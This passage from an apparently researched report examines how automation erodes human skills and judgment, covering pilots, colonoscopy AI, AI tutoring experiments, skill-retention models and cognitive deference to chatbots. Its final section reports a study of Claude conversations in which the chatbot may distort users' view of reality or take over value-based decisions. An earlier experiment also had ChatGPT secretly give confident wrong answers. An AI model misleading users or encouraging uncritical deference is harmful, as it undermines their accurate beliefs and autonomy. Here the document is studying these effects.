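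These were single sessions with small groups of students at elite universities, and they measured how long the students would work, not how they felt about themselves. In a larger test with more mixed results, Dana Chandler and Adam Kapelner hired about 2,500 people online to mark cells in medical images. People told that they were helping cancer researchers did more work than people told nothing about the purpose. People told that their work would be thrown away did as much as those told nothing, but less carefully.

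### Does created work defeat itself?

Elster said that jobs created to give people self-respect would fail to do so. The Marienthal guarantee is the strongest evidence against a broad version of that claim. The employment service said openly that it was creating the jobs to improve participants' lives, yet participants felt more valued by their friends and rated their status no lower. The Rohingya workers thought more highly of themselves than people who were paid the same for almost no work. Neither result would be likely if people automatically saw a created job as a handout.

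Neither result refutes the narrower claim that self-respect can't be a job's *only* purpose. The Austrians restored furniture and looked after children, and the refugees had reason to think that charities wanted their tallies, so both groups had something to be proud of besides being given a job. When the work visibly lost its purpose, as it did with the Lego figures, people lost interest, much as Elster would expect. Feeling useful to society was among the less certain gains in Marienthal, which also fits his argument, but this is weak evidence because it rests on 43 answers.

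Elster was also concerned with what other people think of a person's work. The scale used in Marienthal measured whether participants thought their friends valued them, but not what local taxpayers thought of the bicycle trail. This leaves a gap, because a worker's friends are likely to be kind about her job whether or not it is useful.

In the refugee experiment, the workers' feelings depended on what they believed about the tallies, so they would have felt the same if every sheet had been thrown away without their knowledge. A created job can therefore make people feel better without their contributing anything, and measures of well-being can't show whether they contributed. For a hedonist, feeling better is enough to justify the job. Anyone who wants the contribution to be real also has to check whether the tallies are used.

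### Everyone in these studies lived among workers

All these people lived in societies that other people still ran. A Swede who won the lottery and stayed at home could call a doctor, vote for a council whose decisions mattered and go back to work if she got bored. The American and German payments lasted three years, and the refugees' job lasted eight weeks. The Cherokee dividend is permanent, but it was too small to live on in the years that Akee and colleagues first studied. In Kenya, the charity GiveDirectly has promised whole villages a basic income for twelve years, and early results show no overall fall in work. But the payment is only about 75 cents a day, and the villages still need people to grow maize.

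A three-year trial with a few hundred recipients, in a city where most people still work, can't show whether people would do better or worse if everyone stopped working at once. They might do worse because the colleagues and club members who keep a lottery winner busy would no longer have their own reasons to meet. But they might also do better, as the Germans did when they retired, because nobody would think less of them for having no job.

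The Rohingya camps are in one way the closest match to the receiving town, because outsiders supply the food, the law keeps most people from working, and residents have little control over how the place is run. More than three-quarters of the people in the experiment had symptoms of depression when it began, and a modest job helped. But these refugees had fled massacres, were extremely poor, and couldn't leave. Nobody has yet studied a town whose people have as little to do as the refugees but are as wealthy as the lottery winners.

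## What it takes to keep a skill

A lottery winner who gets bored at home can go back to work partly because she still knows how. If machines had run a town for thirty years, few residents could do the same. Two of the protections discussed earlier are useless unless somebody stays in practice: a crew that can run the water plant by hand, and wells that let the town refuse a bad contract. How much practice that takes, and how many people need it, are largely questions of fact.

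### How skills fade

In 1998 the psychologist Winfred Arthur and colleagues pooled 189 results from 53 studies of people who had learned a task and then stopped doing it. After more than a year without practice, people's performance had fallen by 1.4 standard deviations, enough to take someone from the middle of a freshly trained group to below about 92% of it. They lost more skill at thinking tasks than at physical ones, and more accuracy than speed. The people in such studies have usually only just learned the task, so someone who has done a job for twenty years probably forgets more slowly.

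People also relearn a skill much faster than they first learned it. But Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* that this is little help to a pilot or a doctor who needs the skill at once. If a town's tanks hold three days' water, its people have three days to relearn the skills needed to restore the supply.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) why automated plants are especially prone to this problem. Engineers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the rest, which includes taking over when the automation fails. By then something has usually gone wrong with the plant, so the operator needs more skill than usual but has had less practice than someone who runs the plant by hand. Bainbridge also noticed that the operators who coped well in her day had learned their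 trade before automation, and that their successors would not have that experience. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to step in and so get little practice.

### Pilots who could still fly

Airlines are a good place to test Bainbridge's worry, because autopilots have done most of the flying for decades. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues reported on 16 airline pilots who had flown a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and hold the aircraft steady was mostly intact, even among those who said they rarely flew by hand. They had more trouble with the thinking that goes with manual flight, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step, and recognising that an instrument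 had failed.

This fits Arthur's finding that skill at thinking tasks fades faster. The pilot in the earlier example switches off the autopilot on a calm day to stay in practice, but if she leaves the map display on, she is practising the part of the job she is least likely to lose.

Casner's team had no record of how well these pilots flew before they got used to automation, so some of them may never have been good at navigating without a map. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse on the thinking tasks. Pilots might therefore keep the skill just by following the flight in their heads, although conscientious pilots may be better both at following the flight and at the thinking tasks.

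The governing town's emergency crew could make the same mistake as the pilot. Members who practise opening valves twice a year will probably still be able to open them after a long gap. They are more likely to forget how to work out which valve to close when the chlorine reading makes no sense. A drill that always starts from the same printed checklist wouldn't reveal that they had forgotten.

### Doctors with an AI at the screen

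In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the patient's large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can now scan the live video and draw a box around anything suspicious. Clinics measure a doctor's performance partly by the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish clinics that had introduced such a system in late 2021. The study covered only examinations that 19 doctors did without AI, in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The doctors had an average of 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

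The fall may have other causes. In a review of the study for gastroenterologists, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Zhou (2025) notes that it is unclear whether the later patients examined without AI were chosen at random, and that the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change. The two groups of patients also differed, but more of the later patients were men, who have more adenomas. That difference should have raised the rate slightly, so it strengthens the result. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible, in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in this study.

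A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), has since found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The figures show how often they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
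|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. After allowing for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no clear change from the first period to the last in either group. They also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' unaided detection rates did not fall.

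The two results may both be right. The Polish doctors were using AI on some days and not on others, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Three months is very little time to forget something after 28 years of experience, so if AI did cause the Polish fall, it more likely changed how the doctors searched. In an eye-tracking study that Zhou and Pedersen and colleagues both mention, people's eyes moved around the screen less when the AI was on. A doctor used to waiting for the AI's box might search properly again once she knows it will no longer appear. That would suggest she had kept her skill, but a patient she examines on a single day when the system is down might still get a less thorough search.

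The Norwegian trial is also less reassuring about experienced doctors than it looks. The AI didn't help them find more polyps, and some of the doctors disliked its alerts, so they may have paid it too little attention for it to do much harm to their skills.

### Skills people never learn

The Polish doctors already had their skill when they began using AI, but a student who uses AI from the beginning may never develop the skill. The experiments on students are better because researchers can decide at random who gets the AI.

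*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students practising mathematics in Turkey. Some had a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, and others had a tutor version, built with teachers' input, that gave hints and avoided giving the answer. The rest used textbooks and other traditional resources (Knowledge at Wharton). Practice grades were 48% higher with the plain chatbot and 127% higher with the tutor than with traditional resources. Once they no longer had the AI, students who had used the plain chatbot got grades 17% lower than those who had never had it. The tutor largely avoided this harm, but its users' large advantage in practice also largely disappeared, which suggests that they too had learned much less than their practice grades implied.

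Adults who already know a trade can have the same difficulty with something new. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) paid 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a Python library none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write all the code if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports average scores of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the others. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, the skill a person most needs to check AI-written code. The AI group was not clearly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

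Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by what they did.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
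| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then questioned it until they understood | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The last three groups did about as well as the programmers without AI, or better. That doesn't prove that asking for explanations protects learning. The groups were tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, so those who wanted to understand the library may have asked more questions. Shen and Tamkin expect a greater loss with newer AI agents, which can do the work without the user having to think of a question.

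In the experiment's first pilot, 35% of the people who weren't supposed to use AI used it anyway, and about 25% did so in the next one despite a stricter warning. Any plan that relies on people practising without help will need some way to check that they do.

AI help can also make people give up sooner. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. People who had used AI did worse once they no longer had it, and were more likely to abandon a problem. They may still have had the ability but expected to be given the answer. If this impatience lasts beyond the experiment and extends to other tasks, people will learn fewer skills of any kind.

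Other studies have found that AI helps people learn. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a 2024 study of 274 people, gave some of them hints written by ChatGPT as they worked on mathematics problems. Their scores rose by 17%, compared with under 2% for people who got no help. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, a 2025 study in Krakow by Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, compared three doctors who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it. In the first 1,000 colonoscopies that each did unaided after training, the AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the others in 30.3%. With 6,000 patients, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance differences between patients, but with only three doctors in each group, it could easily be due to differences between the doctors.

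The Krakow result is still plausible. A trainee with a box on her screen has to steer the camera, decide whether the growth is real and answer to a supervisor, and each box shows her something about what she missed. The students with the plain chatbot could skip the reasoning they were supposed to be learning. Learning probably depends more on what the learner still has to do herself than on whether a machine is present.

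An adult who never learned a skill also has nothing to relearn. She needs a teacher, and there may not be one.

### How many learners a skill needs

In 2004, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich published a model of how a group can lose a skill even though everyone tries to learn from the best. Suppose each generation has *N* learners, who all copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. The most common result falls short of that person's skill by an amount α, which is larger for skills that are harder to copy. β measures how much the results vary, and because they vary, a few learners surpass the person they copied, through luck or a good idea.

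Henrich assumes that the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with its longer tail on the skilled side. Mathematicians know how far the best of *N* draws from this curve lies above the most common result. On average the distance is β(0.577 + ln *N*), where ln is the natural logarithm. So if the old master had skill *h*, the best of the new learners has, on average, a skill of

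*h* − α + β(0.577 + ln *N*).

The next generation copies this person instead of the old master, so all its results shift by the difference between the two. Average skill therefore changes each generation by

−α + β(0.577 + ln *N*).

In a larger group, somebody is more likely to beat the master and be copied by everyone else, even though no individual learns any better. Skill holds steady when ln *N* = α/β − 0.577, where *N* is the number of learners. If α/β is 8, the group needs about 1,670 learners.

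| Difficulty of copying (α/β) | Learners needed to hold steady |
|---|---|
| 5 | about 83 |
| 8 | about 1,670 |
| 10 | about 12,400 |

If only 200 people in a town of 20,000 adults learn to run the waterworks, *N* is 200. With α/β at 8, their average skill would fall by about 2.1β each generation. The decline could stop before the skill was lost entirely, because people tend to simplify what they can't master, and simpler techniques are easier to copy. It would stop once α/β fell to about 5.9.

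Henrich used the model to explain why Aboriginal Tasmanians, whom rising seas had cut off from Australia some 10,000 years ago, seem to have given up bone tools and fishing. The anthropologist Dwight Read replied in 2006 that the Tasmanians' simpler tools suited the way they lived. He argued that hunter-gatherers' toolkits depend on their surroundings, such as the risk of relying on a particular food, rather than on how many people there are to copy.

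In 2012, the philosopher Krist Vaesen tested the mathematics of Henrich's model with weaker assumptions about how skill varies and whom people copy, and found that it largely held up. In 2016, though, he and three archaeologists argued that the model doesn't explain the past. People in small societies often learn from their parents rather than from the best performer, and evidence from hunter-gatherers shows no consistent link between population size and the complexity of their tools.

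If learners in Henrich's model copied their parents, the average child would end up α − 0.577β below her parent, however large the group. With α/β at 8, every craft would lose 7.4β of skill per generation and soon disappear. Families have passed on pottery and weaving for centuries, so learners must do something the model leaves out, such as practising until their pots hold water. The model also omits manuals and video, which let people copy a master who died long ago. An AI tutor might make copying easier still.

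So no town should take 1,670 as a target. Experiments give some support to the model's more general claim that a hard skill with few learners is fragile. In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues had groups of 2 to 16 people play a computer game in which they learned to make an arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net. The larger groups were better at preserving the net's design.

### What organisations forget

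Companies can lose skills within a few years, while most of the people who know the work are still alive. The economist Lanier Benkard studied Lockheed's production of the L-1011 TriStar, a wide-body airliner, in the 1970s and early 1980s. Manufacturers usually need fewer hours of labour per aircraft as they build more. Lockheed did at first, but when orders fell and production slowed, the hours per aircraft rose again. Benkard estimated that the company lost about 39% of its accumulated experience each year. At that rate, a factory that stopped work would lose half its experience in about 17 months.

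Benkard inferred this from labour hours and didn't observe anyone forgetting. Some of the loss must have come from workers leaving or changing jobs. The cause hardly matters to a town. If the crew moves away and nobody replaces them, the town will still have the plant's manual but will have lost the people who could explain it.

Written records can help preserve a skill if the people keeping them know what to write down. Until 1989, a plant in Tennessee made a secret material, code-named Fogbank, for some American nuclear warheads. Around 2000 the government decided to refurbish the warheads and needed more of it. A congressional audit in 2009 found that the weapons agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. Engineers built a new facility and reconstructed the old process as well as they could, but the material they made didn't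 work properly.

Los Alamos National Laboratory later explained why. One of the original ingredients had contained an essential impurity, which the modern plant's better purification removed. The original workers did not know the impurity mattered, so even a complete set of their notes might have left it out. Recovering the process took the agency years and many millions of dollars. It succeeded partly because it still had chemists, laboratories and old samples to study, and a society that had also lost its general skill in chemistry would have had no way to begin.

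### Rebuilding the shrine

The Grand Shrine of Ise, in Japan, keeps craft skills in use by repeating the work every 20 years. Carpenters build a new copy of the main buildings on the plot next door, using hand tools and traditional joints, and then take down the old ones. Craftspeople also remake the shrine's swords, textiles and other treasures. The custom goes back to 690. The most recent rebuilding finished in 2013, and the ceremonies for the next, due in 2033, began in May 2025.

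The interval is short enough that a carpenter might take part three times, as an apprentice at 20, a leading craftsman at 40 and a supervisor at 60. Older carpenters who have done the job are always there to correct younger ones who haven't. Each generation also has to produce a building that stands up, which catches mistakes that a written description would miss.

The carpenters keep working during the twenty years between rebuildings. Preparations for each rebuilding take about eight years, and specialists in traditional carpentry also repair and build other shrines and temples. Without this work, the gap would be far too long for them to keep their skills. The ritual both supports this wider trade and depends on it. During the civil wars of the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, the rebuilding lapsed for more than 120 years, and the shrine could resume it partly because people elsewhere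 in Japan still built in wood.

By an engineer's standards the rebuilding is unnecessary, since carpenters could repair the old shrine instead. But worshippers care about having a new shrine and would miss it, so the work isn't kept just for show. The rebuilding also fits Elster's idea that some good things come only as side effects. The carpenters are building a house for a goddess, and the skill survives because they take that job seriously. If a government put up buildings nobody wanted in order to preserve carpentry, it would probably find it harder to attract good apprentices.

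Few towns could get people to treat a pumping station this way, but they could still copy the timing by scheduling each major overhaul before everyone who did the last one has retired.

### A retention budget

Nobody needs to keep every skill. Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, points out that most people no longer calculate with logarithm tables or navigate by the stars, and are no worse off. A doctor can let a machine calculate a patient's risk score, but still needs to know enough to notice when the score is absurd. Yao warns against assuming that an exercise is pointless because a machine can produce the result. Writing an essay may be how a student learns to weigh evidence, even if nobody needs the essay.

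When a skill is worth keeping and needs real cases, people have to handle some cases that a machine could have handled. Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 patients a year for some condition, and a machine can handle them all. If the hospital wants 25 people who could take over, and each needs 20 real cases a year to stay in practice, they will need 25 × 20 = 500 cases, half the total. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured how many cases most skills need.

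Suppose also that the machine makes a serious mistake in 1% of cases and people make one in 3%. Every 100 cases that people handle instead of the machine would then lead to two extra serious mistakes on average.

| Arrangement | Cases people handle | Extra serious mistakes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 25 people with 20 real cases each | 500 | 10 |
| The same, plus one trainee a year who needs 100 cases | 600 | 12, or more if trainees are worse |
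| 25 people with 10 real and 10 simulated cases each | 250 | 5 |
| 25 people with 20 real cases each, after which the machine checks their answers and catches four in five of the extra mistakes | 500 | 2 |

Plans for keeping a skill can easily overlook trainees. If people stay for 25 years, a group of 25 needs about one new member a year. A hospital that budgets only for current staff will eventually lose its skilled team as members age and leave.

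Harming ten patients a year is a lot to accept as insurance against a machine failure. Over a decade, the first arrangement leads to 100 serious mistakes. If the machine failed once in that time and the hospital had nobody to take over, about 19 patients a week would go untreated. Even if going untreated were as bad as a serious mistake, the failure would have to last more than five weeks to do as much harm as the practice had done. If the machine checked people's answers, the practice would lead to 20 mistakes a decade, and an outage of just over a week would justify it.

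Having a machine check people's work afterwards is suitable for reading scans or planning which water mains to replace, where correcting a wrong answer can wait an hour, but not for landing an aircraft. It also gives people the prompt feedback they need to learn. However, they have to commit to an answer before they see the machine's, or they will be in the same position as the doctors waiting for the box. They may also take less care if they know the machine will catch their mistakes.

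The calculation includes only mistakes and outages, but people who understand the work can also question the machine, judge a supplier's claims and refuse a bad contract. The section on responsibility covers whether supervisors can in practice step in when they should. The hospital could cut the cost by keeping five people instead of 25, but they would be easy to lose, and few others could tell whether they were right. Yao makes the related point that a community may keep a few experts and still leave most people affected by a decision with no way to get reasons or a remedy.

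### Who takes the risk

The patients in those 500 cases bear the extra risk, while the benefit goes to everyone who might need the hospital during a failure. Medicine has always had a version of this problem, because every surgeon has a first patient, and has often solved it badly by letting beginners practise on people too poor to choose. The American surgeon Atul Gawande has written that learners must practise on somebody, but that when his own baby son needed a heart specialist, he chose, as most parents would, a senior doctor over the trainee who had helped to save the boy's life.

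Letting doctors practice on patients to keep their skills becomes harder to defend if a machine is clearly safer than any person. Today, a hospital can tell a patient that a supervised trainee is nearly as safe as the supervisor. With such a machine available, it would have to tell her that she was not getting the safest option, so that doctors could treat people who might fall ill during an outage.

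She could agree to this, as people agree to give blood or join a drug trial. If too few people volunteered, a lottery would spread the burden more fairly than letting those with money buy their way out. Choosing cases where mistakes do little harm would reduce the burden, though people who practise only on easy cases may not be ready for hard ones. If the lottery picked a child who then came to serious harm, the parents would have a strong complaint. When the risk is high, the argument for using the machine and finding another way to practise looks overwhelming.

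The governing town has an easier choice. Its crew can run the plant by hand on a mild day, when the tanks are full and a chemist tests the water before anyone drinks it. If the crew makes a mistake, the town loses a few thousand litres of water.

### What simulators can replace

Aviation has gone furthest in replacing real practice with simulators. The best ones reproduce an aircraft so well that an experienced pilot can qualify on a new type without flying it. Her first flight in the real aircraft may have passengers on board, with a training captain beside her. American airline pilots must make three take-offs and landings every 90 days, and those who fall behind can catch up in an approved simulator. Simulators also let pilots practise handling engine fires and other emergencies that are too dangerous to rehearse in the air.

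Pilots usually expect these emergencies. In a 2013 study, Casner and colleagues gave airline pilots in a simulator the same kinds of emergency they practise in training, such as a stall or an engine failure on take-off. The pilots responded well when the exercise followed the usual script, but more slowly and less consistently when the emergency came as a surprise. Airlines can make training less predictable by changing the script, though a pilot in a simulator always knows that something is likely to go wrong.

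Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, and that engineers may not know how a plant will behave in a fault they have predicted but never seen. Better graphics won't solve either problem. The makers of Fogbank could have built an excellent simulator of their process and still left out the impurity, because they didn't know it mattered.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift, or giving them simulator practice if managers found that idea laughable. The governing town can do both. Its crew could rehearse rare failures on a simulator every month, without risking the water supply, and switch off the control system twice a year, which would also reveal any valves that had rusted shut.

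## What practical judgment depends on

A crew that practises often enough will know how to close a valve, but may still not know whether it should. Suppose a water control system has failed, and the crew's leader has two rules. She must shut off any district whose water tests unsafe, and she must never cut the pressure where firefighters are using the hydrants. Both rules are sound, since the first protects people from poisoning and the second protects them from fire. But if the old quarter's water tests unsafe while firefighters are using the hydrants there, she cannot follow both.

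A third rule could rank fires above contamination. That would be right if a family is asleep above the bakery and the water has slightly too little chlorine, but wrong if the fire is in an empty shed and the water contains a pesticide that could kill somebody who drinks it. The town could limit the third rule to "serious" fires, but then the crew leader would have to judge which fires are serious. However many rules the town adds, somebody still has to see which features of the case matter. The crew leader might also remember that the first rule exists to stop people drinking the water. She could then leave the pressure on and send the crew from door to door with a warning and bottled water, which none of the rules mentions.

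Aristotle called this ability *phronesis*, usually translated as "practical wisdom". This report calls it practical judgment. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he says that it deals with particular cases as well as general truths, and that people learn about particular cases through experience. This is why he thinks a young person can be excellent at geometry but not yet wise. He also distinguishes it from cleverness, which is skill at reaching any goal, good or bad. A crew leader might find a clever way to save the bakery, but choose to save it because her cousin owns it.

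In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) apply Aristotle's idea to military AI. A targeting system may correctly identify an enemy soldier who is a lawful target but miss that he is bathing in the sun. Wood and Rebera argue that a person can stop short at the sight of him without having been looking for bathers, though they don't say whether shooting him would be wrong. They conclude that machines lack this kind of judgment because nobody can write it down as rules, reasoning that programmers would have coded it if they could.

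A machine might judge the bakery case well even though nobody has written down rules for doing so. Neural networks learned to recognise faces from examples, without written rules. Nobody can say how such systems reach their results either, which is why Wood and Rebera call them opaque. Whether people will still be able to judge such cases well depends on how they acquire judgment.

### When to trust experience

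The psychologist Daniel Kahneman showed how intuition misleads people, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and other professionals whose intuitions were remarkably good. They worked together to find out where they disagreed, and found that they mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they conclude that a person's intuition deserves trust if she works in a regular environment and has had enough chance to learn its regularities.

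Klein describes a fire lieutenant who suddenly ordered his men out of a house with a kitchen fire. Moments later the floor collapsed, because the main fire was in the basement. The lieutenant credited a sixth sense. Klein's explanation was that the lieutenant had seen many kitchen fires, and this one was too hot and too quiet.

An environment is regular in this sense if the signs a person can observe are reliably related to what happens next. It can still involve a lot of luck, as poker does. The future price of a single stock and distant political events are so nearly unpredictable that decades of experience in forecasting them bring confidence without skill. Learning the regularities takes long practice with quick, clear feedback. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that experience can give accurate feedback only if the task is predictable. Otherwise good decisions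 often turn out badly, and people learn the wrong lesson.

Kahneman compared anaesthetists, who soon see the effects of what they do, with radiologists, who often never learn whether they missed a tumour. A radiologist may feel just as confident as an anaesthetist, but Kahneman and Klein warn that people's confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy.

### When only the rare cases are left

Suppose a waterworks has 1,000 alarms a year. Operators used to deal with all of them, but now a machine deals with 950 and passes on the 50 it can't classify. The river and the pipes are as regular as before, but the operators see them only when the usual signs are misleading. They also get far less practice, as Bainbridge warned, and no longer see the ordinary cases from which they would have learned what is normal. The lieutenant could tell that his fire was unusual only because he had fought many ordinary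 ones.

Operators can still get feedback when a task is automated, since a machine can record how every alarm turned out, but they learn less from it when they see few cases. Someone who decides five yes-or-no cases by tossing a coin will get at least four right about 19% of the time, so an operator who sees five cases of one kind in a year can't easily tell whether her results came from skill or luck.

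Open Forum's *AI's threat to "judgment capital"* similarly argues that young lawyers learn judgment by struggling with conflicting precedents and messy facts, and junior analysts by building models and finding their hidden assumptions. If AI does this work, the firm still gets the work done but may have nobody fit to replace its partners in twenty years. The essay offers no evidence that this is happening, and plenty of junior work, such as checking page numbers, probably teaches little.

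A machine could also give people more practice than they had before. The town could give trainees a thousand old alarms to judge in a few weeks and show them after each one what had happened. Professional Go players improved after they could study a superhuman program's moves. People can therefore still get practice and feedback after automation if somebody arranges them. But training cannot supply regularity for a kind of emergency that has happened only twice. The town then has reason to distrust confident judgments, whether they come from a person or from a machine trained on the same two emergencies.

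### Losing moral skill

The philosopher Shannon Vallor argues in "Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age" (2015) that people can lose moral skills in the same way that machinists lost their craft when factories automated it. She starts from Aristotle's view that people become just by doing just things. Besides good intentions, a person needs to notice when someone needs help and know how to give it without humiliating them. People learn these skills through repeated practice, so if machines take over the situations that call for them, people may never learn them or may gradually lose them. Vallor's examples include automated weapons, which could leave soldiers with less practice in deciding when to hold fire, and robots that care for the sick and old. A son who nurses his father may learn patience that he wouldn't have learned by paying for a robot.

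Vallor's argument resembles Rousse's about the capacity to care, but she gives more weight to the possibility that technology could improve moral skills. Her argument is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. One objection is that moral practice is hard to avoid, since people whose water comes from a machine will still quarrel with their sisters and have to apologise. But settling a family quarrel may be poor preparation for deciding which district goes without water, a decision few people get to practise.

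Practice can also make people worse. A clerk who turns down desperate families every day may become callous, especially if she never hears what happened to them. Moral skill may also be harder to monitor than a skill like flying, where everyone on board can feel the rough landing of a pilot whose skill has declined. A person who has become less considerate may need some of the consideration she has lost to notice the change.

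### Delegating to save judgment

A person with too many decisions to make will make some of them badly, so delegating a few could leave her more attention for the hardest. Wood and Rebera develop this argument by treating judgment as a finite resource that fatigue, stress and overload deplete. They imagine a commander whose enemy is mobilising. She can handle the present threats, but a second front would overwhelm her. She could let an autonomous system shoot down incoming missiles and save her judgment for other decisions.

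Wood and Rebera think this need not cause deskilling, because their default is not to delegate. The commander should hand over a task only if she would otherwise run out of judgment before she had made every critical decision. They imagine her judgment as a meter that runs from 100 to 0. If she has delegated anything, the meter should be close to 0 at the end of the day. Otherwise, she delegated more than she had to.

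The meter is a weak part of the proposal. In 2016, 23 laboratories tested a similar idea, that using self-control drains a limited supply of it, and found almost no effect, though tired people clearly do make mistakes. A commander who planned to finish every day with the meter near 0 would also have nothing left for a surprise attack at midnight. Wood and Rebera admit that they have no sure way to stop people from always handing over the same skill first and letting it fade.

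Their rule would allow much less automation than the receiving town has, and it depends on people being honest with themselves about when they need help.

### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested how people use help that is always available. In three experiments with 1,372 people, they set seven puzzles of a kind that tempts people into a quick wrong answer. In a classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

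Participants with access to ChatGPT could consult it whenever they liked. Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short, confident explanation each time. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 had access to ChatGPT. Those with access consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When it gave them a wrong answer, they followed it about 80% of the time.

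The third experiment tested whether a reward would make its 450 participants more careful. Some of them earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right.

| Share of puzzles answered correctly | Without AI | AI available and right | AI available and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no reward or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
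| Third experiment, reward and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Reward and feedback led people to reject 42% of the AI's wrong answers, up from 20%. They still did much worse when the AI was wrong than when they worked alone, though this experiment tested each person alone on only one puzzle.

Shaw and Nave call it *cognitive surrender* when someone adopts an AI's answer with little scrutiny, rather than using AI as a tool while continuing to think. But they inferred surrender from people's answers and couldn't observe their thinking. The AI's wrong answers were ones that people tend to give without AI, so some participants may have thought about the puzzle and made the same mistake themselves. The 80% figure therefore exaggerates the AI's influence. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm.

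Relying on the AI wasn't foolish, either. In the first experiment, people averaged 45.8% alone, 71.0% when the AI was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. If they used the AI in the same way however reliable it was, they would average 71.0*p* + 31.5(1 − *p*) with an AI that was right a share *p* of the time. This is above 45.8% whenever *p* is above about 36%, so even an AI that was wrong half the time would have raised their average, to about 51%. With reward and feedback, people did better alone, so *p* would have to be above about 53%. Real AI systems solve such puzzles far more reliably than that, and Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be the best choice.

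People may not notice when they should stop deferring to AI. In the first experiment, those with the AI rated their confidence at 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for those without it, and their confidence did not clearly fall when the AI gave them more wrong answers. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) also reports that this suppression persists even when the advice is wrong and people are rewarded for accuracy. Unlike the bakery case, though, these puzzles have one right answer and take a minute or two. Shaw and Nave say that researchers still need to test moral judgment and long-term use.

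### Real conversations with a chatbot

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for a similar loss of judgment in ordinary life. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, another copy of Claude read and rated the conversations, looking for cases in which the chatbot might give users a false picture of reality, make moral judgments for them, or take over decisions that depend on their values.

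Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the chatbot might seriously distort someone's picture of reality, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million daily conversations would have 76,000 such cases a day. Moderate or severe cases of any kind occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software. In some conversations about relationships, people asked what to say to a partner, sent the chatbot's words unchanged and came back for the next message. A few regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me".

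In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Ratings were lower where people seemed to have acted against their own values, but higher than average where they seemed to have adopted a false belief. This fits Kahneman and Klein's warning about confidence, since people who don't realize a belief is false have no reason to complain about the conversation that led them to it.

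The rates are approximate. Claude's ratings were within one step of a human's on a four-step scale over 95% of the time, but a "moderate" case rated "severe" counts as agreement by that measure. Sharma and colleagues saw each conversation in isolation, so they usually couldn't tell what people did next. Among conversations that users had rated, worrying ones became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but this may be because different people were leaving ratings.

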